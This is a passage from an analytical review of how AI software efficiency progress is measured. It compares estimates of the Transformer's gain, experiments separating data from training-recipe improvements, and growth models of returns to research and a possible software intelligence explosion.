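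Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification, but the results fit it only partly. The gains of the "independent" methods shrank considerably, and the combined gain fell by almost half. None of the "dependent" methods reached a gain above 1, so the experiment doesn't show that they help at larger scale. The two sizes also differ only about twofold in parameters, a narrow range for measuring a trend.

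The published losses are also inconsistent with the published gains. At the larger size, the baseline's lowest loss was 3.542, compared with 3.535 for multi-query attention and 3.418 for sparse attention. A method that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition. Sparse attention may therefore have been clearly better at that size, which would support the classification more strongly than the gain of 0.96 does.

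Sanderson and colleagues also used published results to estimate 7-fold to 11-fold gains from mixtures of experts, which they consider scale-dependent. The higher estimate comes from comparing the GPU hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in many other ways. The lower estimate is more reliable because it compares models with the same number of operations per token. Both are far above the constant 2-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues use. If the gain from mixtures of experts grows with scale, the 3,360-fold estimate is too low, and scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the actual gain.

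It is still unclear how common such methods are. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, counts many past pretraining improvements among them. Gundlach and colleagues found only two with a large effect, but they tested few of the candidates at more than one scale.

### One invention, four estimates

The Transformer is the only innovation whose efficiency gain researchers have tried to measure with regressions, published comparisons and new experiments. The estimates range from about 7x to more than 1,000x, and much of the difference comes from how much compute is used and which older method the Transformer is compared with.

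| Source | Older method | Transformer's compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, regression | All other designs in the dataset | 10²² FLOP | 6.6 (3.2 to 28.2) |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | All other designs in the dataset | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Sanderson and colleagues, published translation results | Earlier leading translation systems | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 20 to 50 |
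| Hernandez and Brown, published translation results | A recurrent network from 2014 | As published in 2017 | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiment | LSTM | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation | LSTM | 2017 frontier, about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation | LSTM | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352 with Kaplan's split, about 1,300 with the better one |

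The figure of 61 comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. According to OpenAI's summary, the Transformer beat seq2seq, a translation model from three years earlier, on English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. Compared with GNMT, a newer recurrent system, it used only 9 times less. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper credits a figure of 60 to Ho and colleagues, apparently by mistake. Ho and colleagues mention the 61 only as an example from Hernandez and Brown, and their own estimate is 7.2.

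Sanderson and colleagues based their range of 20 to 50 on results from the paper that introduced the Transformer. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for an earlier system, a ratio of 23. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10²¹ for a system of similar quality, a ratio of 52. But that system was an ensemble of convolutional networks, not an LSTM. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained models, which uses a lot of compute for a slightly better score, so the Transformer's gain would probably have looked much smaller against a single older model.

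At about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the experimental curve gives an efficiency gain of 77 and the translation results give 23, a difference of less than a factor of four despite the different tasks and older methods. The regression looks much harder to reconcile with the curve, because at 10²² FLOP it gives 6.6 and the curve gives over 1,000.

The form of the regression explains most of this gap. The regression uses the same exponents for all designs, so the Transformer's estimated advantage can hardly grow with compute, and any such growth is counted as progress over time. The 6.6 figure would then be the part of the Transformer's advantage that isn't included in the yearly trend.

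### The choice of reference algorithm

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that all have the same design. Each is trained at the compute frontier of its year, so training compute grows over the series.

These models become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, because compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year and the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows roughly with the cube root of its compute. The same models show no progress when compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because their gain stays at a factor of 2 from the first year onward.

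Measured against Kaplan's split, the gain from the better split shrinks with scale at small compute budgets and grows at larger ones. The formula used to calculate the 3.7 figure implies that if compute grows fourfold each year, this gain falls by about 20% a year at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but rises by about 9% a year at 10¹⁹ FLOP and by nearly 60% a year at 10²² FLOP.

Progress measured against dense Transformers is zero because mixtures of experts are assumed to save a factor of 2 at every scale. If Sanderson and colleagues are right that the saving grows with scale, this progress would also be positive, but the result would still depend on the choice of reference.

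The 63% figure measures how much more compute a developer would need each year if it had kept using LSTMs. This helps explain past progress, but no leading developer would go back to LSTMs, so the figure is of little use for estimating how much efficiency developers can still gain over their current methods. A forecast that assumes new inventions will keep raising efficiency at the historical rate can therefore be far too optimistic if compute stops growing.

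## Separating better data from better models by experiment

The experiments in the last two sections used old and new methods to train models on the same text, so they don't measure any gain from better text. Some researchers think that gain accounts for most software progress. Measuring it requires varying the training data as deliberately as Gundlach and colleagues varied the network, then comparing the resulting models in a way that is fair to every dataset.

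### What published results can't distinguish

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity regression can't tell better data from better use of data. The reason is easiest to see in a scaling law that includes quality. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ)

where Q is the quality of the text, from just above 0 to 1 for perfectly clean text, and γ determines how much quality matters. Bad text works like a smaller dataset. In a classical result that they build on, if 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no classification task are wrong, the dataset is worth only 64% of its size ((1 − 2 × 0.1)²).

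If data quality grows at a logarithmic rate of q per year, and better algorithms make each token more effective at a rate of a per year, the data term shrinks at a rate of βa + γq per year. A regression on publication dates estimates only this sum, which was 0.036 in the perplexity study. The sum could come entirely from algorithms, entirely from data quality, or from any mixture of the two. Adding more models wouldn't separate them, because the regression uses publication date as a proxy for both. Subramanyam and colleagues could study quality separately because they corrupted their training text themselves, at seven levels, but nobody has measured Q for the text used to train most published models.

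In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a reader pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as a large efficiency gain without distillation or data chosen to resemble the benchmark. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text included about 20 times as many books, and that better tuning or private methods could also explain the result. The published scores are consistent with all of these explanations.

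Training new models solves this only if they can be scored fairly, and loss isn't a fair score. If each model predicts held-out text from its own corpus, the model with the most predictable corpus gets the lowest loss, even if that corpus is full of repeated boilerplate. Gundlach and colleagues cite fits on two web corpora in which the irreducible loss ranges from 1.68 to 2.01. On their own Transformer curve, reducing loss by 0.33 at 10¹⁸ FLOP is equivalent to using almost nine times as much compute. A difference in predictability alone could therefore look like a large efficiency gain.

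Testing every model on one common text avoids this, but it favours whichever corpus most resembles that text. Researchers who experiment on data therefore usually score models on tasks, such as answering questions, and the result depends on which tasks they choose.

### The argument that most progress is data progress

In his August 2025 essay, Beren Millidge argued from experience and said he had no detailed evidence. He could think of few purely algorithmic changes that had a massive effect in recent years. The main ones were reinforcement learning and "mid-training", a phase between pretraining and post-training, and both depend heavily on their data. He also compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, and wrote that their architectures and training setups are practically identical but Qwen3 performs vastly better. That comparison isn't controlled. Qwen3's datasets were bigger as well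 as better, so part of the difference comes from compute.

Millidge uses "high quality" to mean close to the tasks that people care about and measure. He expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests. On this view, a dataset's quality depends on the tasks used to judge it, and a measured gain from better data applies only to abilities similar to those tested.

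Byrnes agrees that better data has raised benchmark scores. He doubts that it explains the eight-month halving time, which was estimated from perplexity, because he thinks better data lowers perplexity on a fixed text only slightly. This is probably true of some kinds of filtering, but not of all changes in data. As an earlier section described, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training text of a GPT-3 copy cut its WikiText perplexity by about a third. Data could therefore have contributed a good deal to the perplexity trend.

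Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about a 600th of the original cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, and he did not measure the data factor.

A forum post also cited the paper by Gundlach and colleagues as support for Millidge. A commenter objected that the paper's first version explained all but a factor of about 3 of the 22,000-fold gain without data, so data could account for at most a threefold gain over eleven years. Alex Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, rejected both readings. He wrote that the paper measures gains by loss, and that the relationship between loss and performance on tasks is not well understood. He and his co-authors don't claim that data fills the remaining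 gap or explains improvements in capability generally. He thinks many specific changes produced many specific differences in ability, which are hard to measure in a single unit.

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds it plausible that better data accounts for most software progress, but he isn't convinced the numbers support this. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (training text written by AI) and still found very fast progress.

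Millidge ended his essay by proposing a test of his claim. Someone could train the architectures and recipes of 2022 and 2025 on the datasets from both years, with equal compute, and see where the gains come from. He expected the datasets to matter much more. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han's seven recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function and initialization. The seven datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is much larger, and its pages were selected by a classifier trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

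Patel and Han trained each combination of recipe and dataset at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the network size to find the best split between parameters and tokens for that combination. All runs used the GPT-2 tokenizer, a context of 2,048 tokens and the same batch size. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

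To calculate a gain, Patel and Han took the score that the older recipe or dataset reached with a given amount of compute. They then found the smallest amount with which the newer one reached the same score, and divided the first amount by the second. Each point on these curves is an average over at least three runs with different random seeds. From 2019 to 2025, they found:

| Change | Total gain | Yearly factor (with their error range) |
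|---|---|---|
| Newer dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | About 15 (1.57⁶) | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The headline figure is that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Dividing one factor by the other exaggerates the difference, because efficiency gains compound. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data is still clearly larger, at 1.9 times the gain from models (ln 12.0 / ln 3.7).

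### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. If the gains were independent when measured in compute, they would multiply to a joint gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But the joint yearly factor of 1.57 implies a gain of only about 15 over six years, with an error range of 11 to 20. Patel and Han note that they measured the joint gain directly instead of multiplying, but they don't discuss the threefold difference.

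Their evidence for independence comes from a separate set of 49 runs, one for each pairing of recipe and dataset, all at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They fitted

score = average + effect of recipe + effect of dataset

and this explained 88% of the variance in the scores. So a newer dataset raised the score by roughly the same number of points whatever the recipe. But effects that add up in points need not multiply in compute. Suppose the 2019 combination scores 28 points at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 36 at 10¹⁸ and 40 at 10¹⁹, and that new data and a new recipe each add exactly 4 points at every budget:

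| Combination | Compute needed to score 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1 |
| Old recipe, new data | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10 |
| New recipe, old data | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10 |
| New recipe, new data | About 10^17.5 FLOP | About 32 |

The effects on the score add exactly, but the joint gain is 32 instead of the product, 100, because the curve of score against the logarithm of compute bends. The old combination loses 4 points when its compute falls from 10¹⁹ to 10¹⁸ FLOP but 8 points over the next tenfold cut, so the second 4 points save less compute than the first. The gains would multiply exactly if the curve were straight, and the joint gain would be larger than the product if it bent the other way.

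The 88% is also weaker evidence for additivity than it sounds. The remaining 12% of the variance corresponds to a typical error about a third as large as the typical spread of scores (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). Since each pairing had only one run, we can't tell how much of this error is noise and how much is real interaction. The 88% also describes the whole grid, so it could be this high even if there were a sizeable interaction between the newest recipe and the newest data, the one pairing that determines the joint gain.

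The interaction affects how to divide the credit between data and recipe. If Patel and Han measured both single gains from the 2019 combination, the new recipe added only a factor of 1.25 after the new data (15/12), and the new data added a factor of about 4 after the new recipe (15/3.7). A Shapley decomposition of the logarithms gives data 72% of the joint gain and the recipe 28%. Data still contributes more, but multiplying the separate gains would overstate total progress by a factor of about three.

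### How far the result depends on the choices made

The recipe is the less reliable part of the comparison. Patel and Han tuned only the peak learning rate. They searched for its best value at five combinations of model size and amount of data, and used a fitted formula to set it for the rest. For OLMo-2 they used settings that Ai2 had published for small models. They checked at one budget that the chosen rates were at or close to the best, but they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error range.

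The design also excludes several large algorithmic gains, including better tokenizers. It starts after the move to the Transformer and gives every recipe its best split between parameters and tokens, so it leaves out both of the scale-dependent changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total. Different recipes could even have reversed the ranking. By February 2025, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun had cut the training time of a GPT-2-sized model 15-fold with the data held fixed, and their baseline used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, within Patel and Han's range. The speedrun measures loss, and some of its tricks suit only small models. But the recipes in the experiment came from developers who wanted reliable large models, so 3.7 isn't the most that algorithms could have achieved at this scale.

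The data gain depends just as much on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus with 22 kinds of sources, including medical papers, program code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. OLMES covers little of the material in most of those sources, and a programming test would probably favour the Pile. Later developers filtered web pages with classifiers that select useful or educational prose, which is close to the kind of text that raises OLMES scores. Some of the twelvefold gain may therefore come from the kind of test preparation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models. Patel and Han say that other benchmarks would have given very different numbers.

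Patel and Han also partly extrapolated their gains for the Pile and for the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model. That recipe did worse than GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOP on OLMES, although it did better at smaller budgets and had a lower loss on a common web corpus. They suspect noise in the benchmark. These problems affect the middle of the series more than the comparison between 2019 and 2025.

### Why larger models might differ

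Patel and Han give two reasons to expect a different balance at the scale of commercial models. The first is that many improvements to recipes, such as FlashAttention, made large training runs possible without making small ones more efficient.

Their other reason is that large models may need less careful filtering. A large model can train on a lot of bad text and still learn the useful parts, while a small one has little capacity to spare. Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset. Developers now train some models on up to 100 times as much text as the scaling law recommends. If they filtered heavily, they would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, and Patel and Han expect this to work worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality.

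The size of the corpus could instead make the gain from better data grow with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion are enough. A run of 10²¹ FLOP uses about 58 billion and would have to go through OpenWebText more than six times. The larger modern corpora would then have an advantage that the experiment was too small to show. The gain from data over the 2019 baseline could therefore either shrink or grow with scale.

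*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used larger runs, fixing the training recipe and varying only the dataset at five scales from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. The table gives scores for models with about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens. Each score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
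| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (their own) | 44.1 |

The first four datasets are close together. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from this study that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, while DCLM-Baseline gains about a factor of 10. That gain is similar to Patel and Han's 12.0, although the starting points differ. The pattern also suggests that much of the improvement came with recent filtering methods. If so, 1.51 a year is an average over uneven progress.

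Li and colleagues tested ten ways of building a dataset at several scales. Scores at 7 billion parameters correlated well with scores from their smallest models (r = 0.84) and almost perfectly with scores from models of 2.8 billion parameters (r = 0.98). A dataset that is better for small models therefore tends to be better for larger ones, at least over this range, though the size of its advantage may change with scale.

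They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP, after adding code and mathematics to their data. It scored 57.1 on the same tasks, compared with 57.6 for Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. Better data evidently still helps at that scale. But the factor of 6.6 isn't a clean measure of the compute-equivalent gain from better data, because Meta used a different training recipe and trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than is optimal for its size.

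### How filtering produces the gain

The most effective filter that Li and colleagues tested was a simple classifier that rates documents by their words and short phrases, from which they kept the top 10%. The choice of examples that the classifier learns to treat as good matters most. The score was 35.7 when those examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were a mixture of instructions paired with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

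Text that explains and answers questions probably teaches a model more, but it also resembles the benchmarks. Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with questions in MMLU and HellaSwag and retrained the model, and the scores rose slightly. This makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out an advantage from familiarity with the style of the questions.

Improvements in data also interact. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points, but lowered the score of one trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2. Multiplying the gains from separate data improvements to estimate their combined effect would therefore be as risky as doing so with the gains from network ablations.

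### GPT-2 with modern text

Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 give a rougher estimate of the gain from better text. He says OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens. He matched that model's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational web pages, and the smallest GPT-2's score with fewer than 10 billion. If OpenAI used 100 billion tokens for every size, which nobody outside the company has confirmed, the savings are more than 3-fold for the largest model and more than 10-fold for the smallest.

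In his analysis of the speedrun, Gundlach doesn't attribute all of this to better text. OpenAI probably repeated its data about ten times, while Karpathy mostly used each token once, and the smallest GPT-2 had far more training than was optimal for its size. OpenAI could have avoided much of this waste with a larger dataset of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that quality alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4. He moved away from the view that most progress comes from better data, though he finds it more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as advanced mathematics.

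His factor of 2 to 4 is well below Patel and Han's 12.0, and the difference in tests could explain much of the gap. In HellaSwag, a model chooses a plausible continuation of a passage, which is close to ordinary text prediction. OLMES covers ten benchmarks and includes more questions about facts and reasoning.

### Data for post-training

These experiments all concern pretraining, but the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *OpenDataArena* (2025) applies the same idea to post-training. It trained copies of a base model on more than 120 public datasets with the same settings and tested the results on 22 benchmarks. It then compared datasets by release date, from the second quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model throughout.

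The average mathematics score rose from about 35 to about 56, with almost all of the gain after early 2024. Scores for general abilities started high and stayed flat, and programming scores fluctuated without a clear trend. Better post-training data therefore improved mathematics scores a lot and the others little, a difference that a single yearly factor would hide. The study reports its results in points and gives no curve for converting them into compute.

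Training on the strongest mathematics dataset almost erased the difference in scores between two base models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 40 to 77.4, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 16 to 74.5. But the dataset consists largely of solutions written by a stronger AI model, so these gains are partly distillation.

The value of a dataset can also depend on the base model, so an estimate made with one model may not hold for the next. Mathematics datasets ranked nearly the same for Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.28 for programming and −0.32 for general abilities, where datasets that helped one model more tended to help the other less. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 had already learned what the general datasets teach.

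Contamination may account for some of the gains. *OpenDataArena* traced the datasets' origins and found that one included the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH and another included the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Both benchmarks are among the paper's 22 tests. Developers often build new datasets from old ones, so test questions can spread unintentionally.

### Data that nobody has measured this way

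Patel and Han compared different selections of public text, mostly from the same crawl of the web. They did not test synthetic data, text that companies pay experts to write, or environments for reinforcement learning, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. These may matter more for current models than web filtering. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell such data, at around $1 billion each. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. The spending shows that the companies expect the data to be valuable, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves.

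Some of the missing experiments would be fairly simple. Patel and Han suggest comparing a model trained repeatedly on a small, high-quality corpus with one trained on synthetic variations of that corpus. Researchers outside the leading companies could do this at small scale. But they can't buy those companies' private datasets, and testing reinforcement-learning environments requires a model that can already do some of the tasks.

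Synthetic data also blurs the line between data and algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that it should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it, citing AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. Data and algorithms are even harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because the environments and the training method are useless without each other. If neither has any effect alone, a Shapley decomposition gives each half the credit, however much work went into either.

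## Growth models: time, research effort or compute

A yearly efficiency factor describes past growth, so using it to forecast requires an assumption about what caused that growth, since the cause may speed up, slow down or stop. The usual candidates are calendar time, research effort and training compute. All three have risen together, so each fits published results about equally well, but the forecasts based on them are very different.

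### One trend, three explanations

The 2024 perplexity study assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate over time. Time is a proxy here for everything else that was changing, so extending the trend assumes that all of it will keep changing at the same pace.

Economists usually explain technical progress by the effort that goes into research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For software efficiency A, it is

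(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, I is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate only 1.4-fold, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers produce only half the percentage growth once efficiency has doubled. If λ and β are both zero, research drops out of the formula and the growth rate is constant, as in the perplexity study.

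Measured efficiency may also grow partly because training runs get larger, as with the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. Suppose a new method's gain over an old one rises as C^0.3, where C is the compute used to train the new method. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, an estimate Gundlach and colleagues use, measured efficiency would grow 1.53-fold a year (4.1^0.3) with no new invention. Patel and Han measured a similar 1.57, but the match is a coincidence because they held compute equal.

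To see how much the choice matters, suppose that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year while compute grew 4.1-fold. A time trend fits this history perfectly. So does the Jones formula with λ and β both equal to 1, and so does a gain that rises as C^0.78. Over the next five years, they predict these total gains in efficiency:

| What happens next | Time trend | Research effort | Training compute |
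|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and compute keep growing | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| Only compute stops growing | 243 | 243 | 1 |
| Only effort stops growing | 243 | 6.5 | 243 |
| Both stop growing | 243 | 6.5 | 1 |

The 6.5 is above 1 because researchers keep working when their number stops growing. They just find each further improvement harder.

The second row assumes that researchers don't need more compute to make discoveries. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do in their work on time horizons. They use the Jones formula with the compute used for experiments as the only input, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that models will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the simple trend continued. Adding human researchers to the formula gives the same result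 if hiring slows along with compute growth.

The forecast's dates are probably too late, because they start from a doubling time of seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR has since measured a doubling time of 131 days for the period from 2023 onwards. But the forecast still shows how a slowdown in compute could reduce software progress even if no method depended on scale.

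### What the historical record can identify

When efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. All pairs of λ and β with that ratio fit equally well, but they give different forecasts. In the table above, setting both to 0.5 would change the 6.5 to 14.

Erdil and colleagues show how serious this problem is using US productivity data. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974. The 67 yearly observations contain about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as 3 uncorrelated ones. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect. One can still believe that research raises productivity, but mostly for reasons other than this dataset.

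Computer chess gives a clearer result because effort rose less smoothly there. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests run each day on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and efficiency by how little computation Stockfish needed for a given playing strength. They estimated λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and could reject a λ of zero (p ≈ 0.004). Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in tests would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. The 0.83 estimate could still be biased, because people may put more effort into a project when it looks promising.

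For language models, researchers mostly have to use the simple division, because staff numbers, chips and training budgets have all grown roughly 2-fold to 4-fold a year with few interruptions. In this respect, the data resemble those for the US economy more than those for chess.

### Returns to research

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the right side of the Jones formula must also stay constant, so the effect of growing effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This means that λg_R = βg_A, and therefore

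returns to research = λ/β = g_A/g_R

where g_A and g_R are the logarithmic growth rates of efficiency and research effort. Returns of 1 mean that efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If research effort triples every year, the range of estimates for software progress gives:

| Software progress per year | Returns to research | Efficiency gain from doubling cumulative effort |
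|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 1.3-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 2-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 4.3-fold |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because effort includes more than people. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems as research assistants. They average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. The justification is that a company trying to keep its costs down will move money between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whichever input it buys. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%.

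For example, if a third of spending goes to salaries and two thirds to experiments, and each year staff doubles while compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold, research effort grows 2.8-fold a year (2^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3)). Nobody outside the companies knows the actual shares. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year because estimates of growth in both staff and chips are near that figure. Their assumption may already be too low. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than assumed, returns are lower for any given rate of software progress.

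### When AI does the research

Returns to research matter so much because of the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. Suppose they do all of it on a fixed number of chips, K. If more efficient software lets the same chips do proportionally more research, effort is I = K × A, and the Jones formula becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × K^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, returns are above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner, so progress accelerates even with no new chips or people. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. If returns are below 1, progress continues but slows down. The three rows of the table above therefore correspond to a feedback loop that slows down, one exactly at the threshold, and one that accelerates strongly.

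Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from estimates that training efficiency doubles about every 8 months and the cost of running models halves about every 4. They consider the first too slow, because it leaves out post-training, and the second too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware. They settle on a doubling time of 6 months for both kinds of efficiency, or a 4-fold gain a year, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown. They also argue that fixed compute wouldn't necessarily stop the acceleration, because more efficient software would also shorten experiments and training runs.

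The feedback loop in this argument depends on how efficiently models run, but most estimates measure how efficiently they are trained. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed benchmark score has fallen. He pools this with estimates based on training and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Compared with staff growth of about 2.4-fold, that gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, since otherwise the tasks left to humans would hold up progress. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

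His more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The simulations leave out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training stops the process. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra research labour can make up for a lack of experimental compute. It can do so quite easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all in a second version, which assumes that experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. Both versions use the same data from AI companies, so the difference between their results comes almost entirely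 from the assumption about experiments.

Historical returns may also not apply to millions of AI researchers. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress may be limited by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results. In the Jones formula, λ would then fall as effort becomes very large.

### Two corrections in opposite directions

Anson Ho, in his survey for Epoch AI, gives two reasons why earlier estimates of returns are probably wrong. The first, which makes an explosion more likely, is that they used software progress of 3-fold a year, and Ho now thinks 10-fold is closer. He expects this to raise returns "several-fold". The simple ratio of growth rates gives a 2.1-fold increase (ln 10 / ln 3), and even that could be too high, because Ho isn't sure that progress was equally fast before the recent growth in post-training. The 10-fold rate and the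 growth in research effort may therefore describe different periods.

His other correction makes an explosion less likely. If part of software progress came from larger training runs, crediting all of it to research overstates what research can achieve by itself. In the earlier example, if larger runs contribute a factor of 1.53 each year, research accounts for a factor of 1.96 in a 3-fold gain, and returns fall from 1.0 to 0.61. In a 10-fold gain, research accounts for a factor of 6.5, and returns fall from 2.1 to 1.7.

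On this arithmetic, Ho's higher rate outweighs the correction for scale. To bring returns back down to 1, the gain from larger runs would have to rise as C^0.85, much faster than in the LSTM comparison. But the subtraction corrects only the credit for past progress, and future inventions may also need larger runs to be useful. Ho came to think an explosion less likely than before, though he doesn't believe compute rules it out. He also points out that better data may depend less on scale than better architectures do.

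This subtraction shouldn't be applied to experiments that already hold compute fixed, such as Patel and Han's. Their 1.57-fold gain implies returns of about 0.41 if research effort tripled each year, but they tested only public methods at small scale.

### Efficiency that compute has to unlock

Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show what fixed compute could do to future inventions. The conventional one, which researchers use to calculate software progress as a residual, is

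capability = A × T

With this formula, better methods raise capability without limit, even if training compute (T) never changes. Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative formula, better methods help only while A is smaller than T. If A is 10 and T is 100, both formulas give a capability of 1,000. If research then raises A to 1,000 with no extra compute, the conventional formula gives 100,000, but the alternative gives only 10,000, because raising A above 100 has no effect until someone builds a larger computer.

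Once A is larger than T, capability in the alternative model is T². A researcher who measures efficiency by dividing capability by compute gets T, and would report rapid software progress when the gain came entirely from scaling up compute.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues show conclusively that A × T is wrong. That seems too strong for results from very small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues offer the alternative, that new methods have no effect without more compute, only as an extreme case. It is too extreme to describe the recent past, because Patel and Han measured a 15-fold gain at fixed budgets.

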